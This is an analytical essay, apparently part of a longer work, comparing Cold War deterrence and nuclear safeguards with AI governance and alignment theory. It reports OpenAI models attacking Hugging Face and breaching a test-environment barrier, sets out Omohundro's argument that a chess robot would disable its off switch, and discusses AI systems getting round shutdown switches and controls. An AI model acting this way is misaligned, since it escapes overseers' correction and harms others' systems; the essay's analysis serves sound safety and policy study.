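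In Intelligence Rising, a board game that academics have been developing since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's results support the worry that competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. Governments that fall behind in the game sometimes turn to military action. In the 2025 model, neither the cautious country nor the losing country can do this.

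### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. No country would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, they argued, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. Rivals might secretly degrade the training of a model, launch a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb data centers.

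Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a rival's superintelligence project would threaten a country's survival whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it. They compared a country facing the sole owner of superintelligence to the Aztecs facing the conquistadors. They thought governments were already in a state of mutual deterrence, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Their strategy also included keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening each country's economy and armed forces.

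RAND did not use the 2025 model to study such threats, but the model can be used to calculate what chance of success an attack would need to deter acceleration. Suppose that c is 10 and that a successful attack swaps the two countries' chances of finishing first, so that the accelerating country's chance falls from 70% to 30%. The threat then deters acceleration if the attack has at least a 19% chance of success. If the prize for finishing first is 1,000 instead of 100, the attack needs at least a 47% chance. The belief that superintelligence means world domination therefore makes a rival harder to deter, even though it also makes sabotage look more necessary.

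Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, set out several objections that he and two RAND colleagues had raised:

- Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory, so the threat is not credible.
- There is no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and intelligence about it would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war.
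- A country that reached superintelligence before its rival acted might be able to block the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry.
- Each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

The second objection is partly the old problem of false alarms. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough, and that an intelligence indicator is eight times as likely to appear if the rival is close as if it is not. A government that attacked whenever the indicator appeared would be wrong about 93% of the time.

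In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, supporters of the proposal replied to RAND, which had called the threat "unilateral and coercive". They argued that RAND mistook self-defense for aggression, since a bid for superintelligence dominance could itself be an act of war. They also pointed out that even when little is at stake, intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and military cyber units prepare to disrupt it. They thought Chinese analysts could see the importance of AI as clearly as American ones.

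The mutual sabotage proposal gives good reason to expect that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other, but it does not show that the result would be stable. Mazarr's most important point is that the proposal reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while mutual sabotage depends on each side's readiness to strike first. In that respect, the situation would be more like the 1950s, when bomber bases were vulnerable, than the later period when submarines made retaliation secure.

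The objection about hitting hundreds of targets is weaker, because a saboteur might need to delay only one leading project and might do that with a cyberattack, without destroying any buildings. But in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford, another critic of the proposal, was also skeptical of the analogy with nuclear deterrence.

### Riding out the transition

RAND's own alternative, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also borrowed from the Cold War. It proposed that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first. The country would make its AI companies, data centers and supporting systems harder to disrupt, and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. Like Wohlstetter's work on survivable bombers, the strategy is meant to reduce what an enemy could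 gain from a first strike. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review on a blog, the plan would create an intelligence center to watch for dangerous uses of AI abroad and a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up work on countermeasures. The reviewer doubts that new agencies would make the government faster, and sees a tension in assuming that spies cannot reliably detect the approach of AGI but can detect dangerous applications in time to respond. These assumptions are more compatible than the reviewer suggests, because a new weapon may need factories, tests and training that are easier to see than progress inside a model. Cyberattacks need none of these, so detecting them in time remains a serious difficulty.

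In terms of the 2025 model, resilience raises B, because coming second is less damaging for a country that can protect itself. Suppose B rises from 20 to 60 for both countries and c stays at 10. The advantage of accelerating against a cautious rival then falls from 16 to 8, which is less than the cost, so mutual caution becomes stable even though the dangers of AI haven't changed.

If only the United States becomes resilient, the race continues. China still has B at 20 and accelerates whatever the United States does, so the United States accelerates too. Resilience is still worth having because the United States gets a payoff of 70 instead of 50. To stop the race, however, it would also need China to feel secure about coming second. Schelling reached a similarly awkward conclusion in 1958, when he found that a government could gain by paying for its enemy's warning system.

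Mazarr's version of the strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, partly meets this need. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would show restraint in using new AI capabilities so that China would not expect to be subjugated. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI development and prepare the whole society for disruption. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough.

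Resilience has less effect on c. Hardening a data center helps protect it against foreign attack, but the people inside can still lose control of the model they are training. Mazarr includes AI alignment and control in his resilience program for this reason.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argued that AGI would not free the great powers from their vulnerability to each other's nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to destroy a rival's whole nuclear force in a single attempt that it could never realistically rehearse. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command computers off outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country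 with a much stronger economy and army could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon was more worried that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves.

If Fearon is right, the military part of the gap between A and B is smaller than people who fear world domination assume. But in the same collection, Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the Rideout strategy, warned that leaders might attack a rival's AI program because they expected it to make a disarming first strike possible, even if they were wrong. He described three ways to discourage such an attack: making it unlikely to succeed, threatening retaliation, and offering rewards or reassurance. All three come from Cold War deterrence theory, and AI does not make them obsolete. Mazarr finds little sign of this fear so far. He reports that most Chinese experts expect a gradual competition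 in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

### Where it breaks down

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argued that a central weakness of deterrence by sabotage is that it depends on knowing how far a rival has come, which is hard to observe. Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, but a satellite photograph of a data center does not show what its computers are learning. The problem is just as serious for an agreement to be cautious, since the grim trigger works only if each side can see what the other is doing.

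Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, explained why ordinary inspections might not solve the problem. Military and civilian AI can be almost identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They proposed an "AI cartel" of leading governments and companies that would require military systems to be visibly different, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep their access to markets. This could make some weapons easier to monitor, but it would not show a government how close a rival's civilian laboratory was to AGI.

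Private companies also make acceleration harder to control. The 2025 model treats each country as a single player that can tell its developers what to do, the same simplification that Allison criticized in 1968. If a government prefers caution but each of its three leading companies has an independent 30% chance of accelerating anyway, the chance that at least one does so is 66%. In the RAND model, one is enough to cause the full harm to both countries. A foreign government might also see that company's decision as national policy.

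Researchers disagree about how the speed of change affects stability. Sarah Kreps argued that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought speed itself was the danger because it pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. Brundage has the stronger case, because Kreps's argument depends on getting both speed and openness, and a country racing to finish first has little reason to be open about its progress.

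The bomber bases Wohlstetter studied started becoming obsolete as soon as long-range missiles appeared, and AI could make a defense obsolete much faster. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, partly because factories and laboratories need time to turn new ideas into usable products. That pace would give resilience time to work. If an AI system could rapidly improve itself, with each advance making the next one quicker, there might not be enough time, and the country that came second might find its preparations useless before it could adapt them.

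The largest difference between a nuclear warhead and AGI is that a warhead has no goals and does not act on its own. In the 2025 model, AGI is a prize that the winner owns, and the danger that it will not obey is only part of c. The model also treats c as independent of the reward, A, though Abraham and colleagues recognize that a higher reward may come with a higher risk. A more capable system could be worth more to a country that controls it but also harder to control.

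An AI system that acts on its own would make deterrence by sabotage especially risky. Mueller noted that governments may struggle to tell who is behind a cyberattack. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in 2026 without instructions and apparently without the company's knowledge. If a model broke into a Chinese data center in the same way while the United States and China were threatening to sabotage each other, Chinese officials would have good reason to think the United States had carried out its threat, and American officials might not yet know that anything had happened.

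## Which Cold War assumptions entered AI alignment and governance

Alignment researchers often describe advanced AI with the same mathematics that RAND used to describe Soviet leaders. People who write AI policy talk about thresholds, warning signs and humans in the loop, as nuclear planners do. People who face similar problems can reach similar answers independently, so these similarities alone don't show that the ideas came from the Cold War. Showing that requires better evidence, such as a citation, a shared author or a common funder.

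Money connects the two fields, but much of it has gone from alignment funders to defense think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of alignment research, helped pay for the recent AI work at RAND and CSET. Some ideas moved in the same direction. For example, CSET took its 2021 categories of AI failure from DeepMind's safety team.

### From expected utility to AI drives

The clearest line of citations into alignment theory starts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on utility. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design from von Neumann's microeconomics. He gave a shorter version of the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. Ronald Arkin had spoken there about the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might wish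 he were discussing chess machines. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could be dangerous.

His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. A system with a goal gains by improving itself, because a better algorithm helps with every later decision.
2. Before it changes itself, it needs to work out exactly what its goals are, so that the next version will pursue the same ones.
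3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. A self-improving system will remove such faults, including ones that no competitor has exploited yet.
4. Without these faults, it will behave as if it were maximizing expected utility.
5. For almost any goal, it will do better if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and acquires more resources.

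In an invented example, a chess robot would win 100 more games if it stayed on and none if it were switched off. There is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off, and disabling the switch would take as long as winning two games. The robot would win 90 games on average if it left the switch alone and 98 if it disabled it, so it disables it. The calculation has the same form as the one for a first strike in a crisis.

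Omohundro also allowed for cases in which a system would change its own goals. One case, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is a form of deterrence. A system could give itself a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would harm the system itself, and reveal this desire to a rival so the rival would believe its threats. This closely resembles Schelling's idea of commitment, applied to an agent that can rewrite its own preferences. Omohundro attributed the general idea to game theory and did not mention Schelling.

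In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument into his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. He credited Omohundro with "two pioneering papers", but his reference list includes neither von Neumann and Morgenstern nor any Cold War strategist. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales likewise names Omohundro and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as sources of the argument that advanced AI will act as if maximizing expected utility.

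This line of citations does not go through RAND. RAND's analysts and the alignment researchers both drew on a theory of consistent preferences that von Neumann and Morgenstern had published before RAND existed. Schelling treated such preferences as a convenient benchmark that real leaders would often fail to meet, while Omohundro predicted that machines would come closer to it than people do.

### The coherence arguments and their critics

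Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gave the best-known version of the argument. In one example, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with an orange and five apples, three fewer than she started with, and has gained nothing in return. She has followed a dominated strategy, one that does worse than some alternative by her own standards. Yudkowsky argued that an agent that avoids such losses must act as if it put consistent values on everything it wants.

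He applied the same reasoning to a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If no single price per life can explain the administrator's choices, moving the money around would save more people. RAND's systems analysts compared bomber bases in a similar way, but the similarity is weak evidence of influence, because anyone with a limited budget faces the same problem.

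The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objected that none of the theorems people usually cite proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as an expected-utility maximizer if and only if its preferences meet their four conditions, but they did not prove that an agent that breaks a condition will lose anything. Thornley focused on completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options.

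Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they valued the two exactly equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. For many people it would not, because their preferences are incomplete, meaning they neither rank the two items nor value them exactly equally. Such a person might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. They can avoid this loss while keeping their incomplete preferences by never taking something worse than an option they have already turned down.

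A government might be unable to rank losing an ally against accepting some risk of nuclear war, even as equally bad. RAND's payoff tables could not represent this because each outcome needed a number. Thornley hopes that such gaps in preferences could make AI safer, because a system with no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown would have less reason to resist being shut down.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, that almost any behavior maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches. The creature perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. Even Alice's trades make sense if she enjoys trading. The mathematics alone therefore cannot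 show that an AI will resist shutdown. AI Impacts replies that coherence still pushes systems toward pursuing goals, even if it does not guarantee that they will.

Thornley and Shah are right that the theorems alone do not show AI is dangerous. Predicting danger also requires a reason to think the system will pursue particular results in the world, and developers supply one when they train models to complete tasks. In 2026, OpenAI's models treated the barrier around their test environment as a problem to solve, much as Omohundro had predicted, though IST saw no sign of a larger goal behind this behavior. Current models also fall well short of Omohundro's ideal of consistency. On the CSIS benchmark, they sometimes switched between nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question.

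Economists have found a more modest use for the same mathematics. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes giving language models made-up choice problems and calculating how far their answers depart from any consistent set of preferences. The test needs no human ratings, and developers could use the result as a penalty in training. But it measures only consistency, so a model that consistently preferred nuclear war to peace could still get a perfect score.

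### Levels, ladders and warning time

AI companies and government advisers often sort AI dangers into levels, with stricter precautions at each one. A level usually describes what a model can do or how it has behaved, so that people know which precautions to take. This makes the scales closer to the staged alerts that RAND proposed for bombers in 1956 than to Kahn's escalation ladder, which they resemble. Most steps on Kahn's ladder were moves that a government might choose to pressure another government.

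Not all of these scales draw on military sources. When Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, it said it had modeled them loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. IST's scale for loss of control, however, draws on the warning methods of intelligence agencies. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises grew out of its nuclear exercises, which began only after the Cold War.

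Some groups now deliberately borrow from nuclear policy. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) and the Future of Life Institute brought together specialists in AI, nuclear risk and nonproliferation to discuss which lessons of the nuclear age apply to AI and how AI might help reduce nuclear risks.

Warning time is harder to apply to AI. A nuclear planner knows roughly how long a missile takes to arrive and can work out how many minutes remain to decide, but nobody has a comparable figure for an AI system that is escaping control. The attack on Hugging Face lasted for days, yet OpenAI apparently did not notice it at the time. Someone watching from the start would have had time to stop the models, but probably not to check every step, because the models took an average of nearly three actions a minute.

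### Wiener and the wrong purpose

In a December 1959 lecture, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener described the danger of understanding a machine too late. He disputed the common belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and can therefore always be controlled. His counterexample was a checkers program that could beat the person who had written it after 10 to 20 hours of practice. People who played against it found its strategy original.

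Wiener thought people might eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps long after it had finished its task. By then it could be too late to intervene, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. He also compared people in charge of a fast machine to patients with ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. Similarly, a shutdown switch does not help someone who does not know when to press it.

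A machine that works perfectly can still cause a disaster if its purpose is wrong. Wiener imagined a computer that runs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and bankrupts the owner by making bottles nobody will buy. He compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally, and warned that people must give a machine the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it."

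Norbert Wiener's military example was a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win "on points" and sacrifice national survival. Payne's 2026 games had such a rule, since a model could win by starting an all-out nuclear war.

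The think tanks' classic studies mostly assumed that a machine would either do what its builders intended or break, as NORAD's computers did. Kahn's Doomsday Machine was terrible because it would work as designed. Wiener worried about a machine that would find an effective way to achieve something its owners did not want. Parnas came closer to this problem in 1985, when he argued that nobody knew enough to write a trustworthy specification for missile defense, but his concern was software that would fail against an unexpected attack.

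Wiener also doubted that game theory described real conflict well. He pointed out that Admiral Nelson did not plan for a perfect opponent. Nelson knew the navies he faced were inexperienced, so he took risks that would have been foolish against a better navy. Wiener advised studying an opponent's record, but RAND analysts could do this only to a limited extent with Soviet leaders and nuclear war.

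Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 that the first machine more intelligent than any person would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Bostrom's 2012 paper on AI motivation doesn't cite Turing, Good or Wiener, although it covers some of the same ideas. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the AI forum LessWrong, expresses surprise at how much Wiener's concerns overlapped with the forum's own discussions. That surprise suggests that at least some of the later writers rediscovered the problem independently.

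### Weapon locks and shutdown switches

Several nuclear safeguards have rough counterparts in AI, but each relies on conditions that an AI system may not meet.

| Nuclear safeguard | Closest AI counterpart | Why the comparison is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A coded lock keeps a weapon unusable without the code | A shutdown switch, or limits on what a model can access | A capable model may look for a way around the barrier |
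| Two people must agree to a sensitive operation | A person or a second program must approve a risky action | Two copies of one model may make the same mistake |
| A bomber turns back unless it receives a "go" order | An AI agent stops unless someone renews its permission | The agent may have started other programs that keep running |
| Only the president can order nuclear use | A government or company decides what its AI may do | The right to give orders does not make the system carry them out as intended |

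The presidential example also shows how much the meaning of human control can vary. Lin (2025) begins a list of principles for using AI in nuclear forces by stating that people remain the most essential part of nuclear command and control. American doctrine more specifically defines nuclear command and control as the president's exercise of authority, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The doctrine also requires command and control to be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring.

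None of these requirements gives anyone else a say in whether to fight. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Launch Authority* explains that the secretary of defense passes on a president's order but cannot veto it, and that the two-person rule applies to the crews below. China also gives the authority to one person, the chairman of its Central Military Commission, according to AI Frontiers. Nuclear control therefore does more to protect a leader's authority than to check the leader's judgment. Alignment researchers usually ask a different question, whether people can correct a machine. An AI that obeyed a president perfectly would be correctable but could still carry out a disastrous order.

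*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) addresses both problems and draws openly on nuclear practice. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Torges argues that subordinates in today's armed forces provide a check because they can question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. An illegal order that must pass through five officers, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing, has about a 33% chance of getting through. If programs that always obey replace all five officers, the order is certain to get through.

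As machines replace more people, fewer and fewer points control most of the force. A hacker, a leader planning a coup or a misaligned AI system could then take over much of it at once. Torges groups the nuclear safeguards that might help into three kinds:

- Integrity of command makes sure that forces act only on genuine orders.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one point can reach, and avoids weaknesses that the whole force shares.
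- Soundness of command checks the order itself, for example by requiring more than one person to agree or by having subordinates refuse illegal orders.

Containment addresses the same danger that shared faults create in identical weapons. Dividing the force among independent networks makes an attacker more likely to take over part of it but far less likely to take over all of it.

Torges expects commanders to accept the safeguards for integrity and containment because these protect their control. They are more likely to resist safeguards for soundness of command, which limit what they can do and usually need their consent. The nuclear record supports this, because presidents accepted locks and two-person rules for everyone below them but kept sole authority. A government that copied nuclear practice unchanged would probably copy this weakness too.

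### Human control as a political principle

Governments have started to apply the idea of human control to AI research as well as to weapons. On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains that Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Under its four proposed guardrails:

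- AI would do what people want, and people could tell when it was going wrong and step in.
- Developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts could check how developers manage those risks.
- AI would serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The principle resembles the pledges on nuclear weapons, but the announcement does not mention them. The immediate cause was AI companies' growing use of AI to develop new models. In a parliamentary exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, a member of Parliament, said some companies were beginning to do this "without humans in the loop". In military policy, that phrase usually concerns who approves an attack. Byrne applied it to the supervision of research, where a person might approve every experiment and still not understand the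 resulting model.

Burnham's principle is also harder to carry out than the nuclear pledges, because governments already have the kind of control those pledges cover, while nobody knows how to guarantee the kind he calls for. He was responding partly to a letter from the UK AI Security Institute. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's leaders wrote that there is no known way to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. According to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

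Governments could require incident reports and outside inspections now. The first guardrail depends on research that has not yet succeeded, so a country could sign the compact in good faith and still be unable to comply.

### Arguments over the nuclear comparison

One argument against comparing AI to nuclear weapons is that an AI agent could look for ways around its safeguards, which a warhead cannot do. Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would treat a barrier as a problem to solve, and might build other programs to do what its designers had forbidden it to do itself. Another argument is that nuclear weapons are scarce and governments guard them, while millions of people use AI for ordinary work and anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them.

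Thinking of AI as a weapon can also lead officials to worry about the wrong thing. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers it possible that superintelligence will give the first country to build it a wonder weapon that can disable an enemy's command systems, though it notes that experts disagree about when superintelligence might arrive and how much it would change. A government that focuses on this possibility may put more effort into getting superintelligence first than into making sure it can be controlled. The rational-actor model can also mislead people by encouraging them to look for a clever machine with a plan. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo had no reported plan, but people passed on its error.

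Supporters of the comparison can reply that nuclear safeguards were also meant to stop people who would try to defeat them. Iklé wanted locks on weapons partly because a disturbed officer might try to set one off and would look for a way around the locks. RAND's systems analysts likewise assumed an enemy who would study a defense and adapt to it. That is better preparation for a capable AI than ordinary accident prevention, which usually assumes that a faulty part will not adapt to get around the safety system.

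Nuclear history also offers unusually detailed evidence of how people behave around warning machines. It shows why checks need independent information, a lesson that applies to AI whether or not the AI has goals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security nonprofit, interviewed 32 experts for a study of AI and other new technologies. NTI (2025) reports a concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because these technologies can make the information that person relies on less trustworthy. NORAD's officers avoided that problem by checking the sensors directly.

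The supporters have the better argument about the organizations around AI, but not about the most capable systems, where the critics are more convincing. Iklé's disturbed officer was no more intelligent than the engineers who designed the lock and could not redesign it. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so a future system might have helped write the safeguards meant to restrain it.
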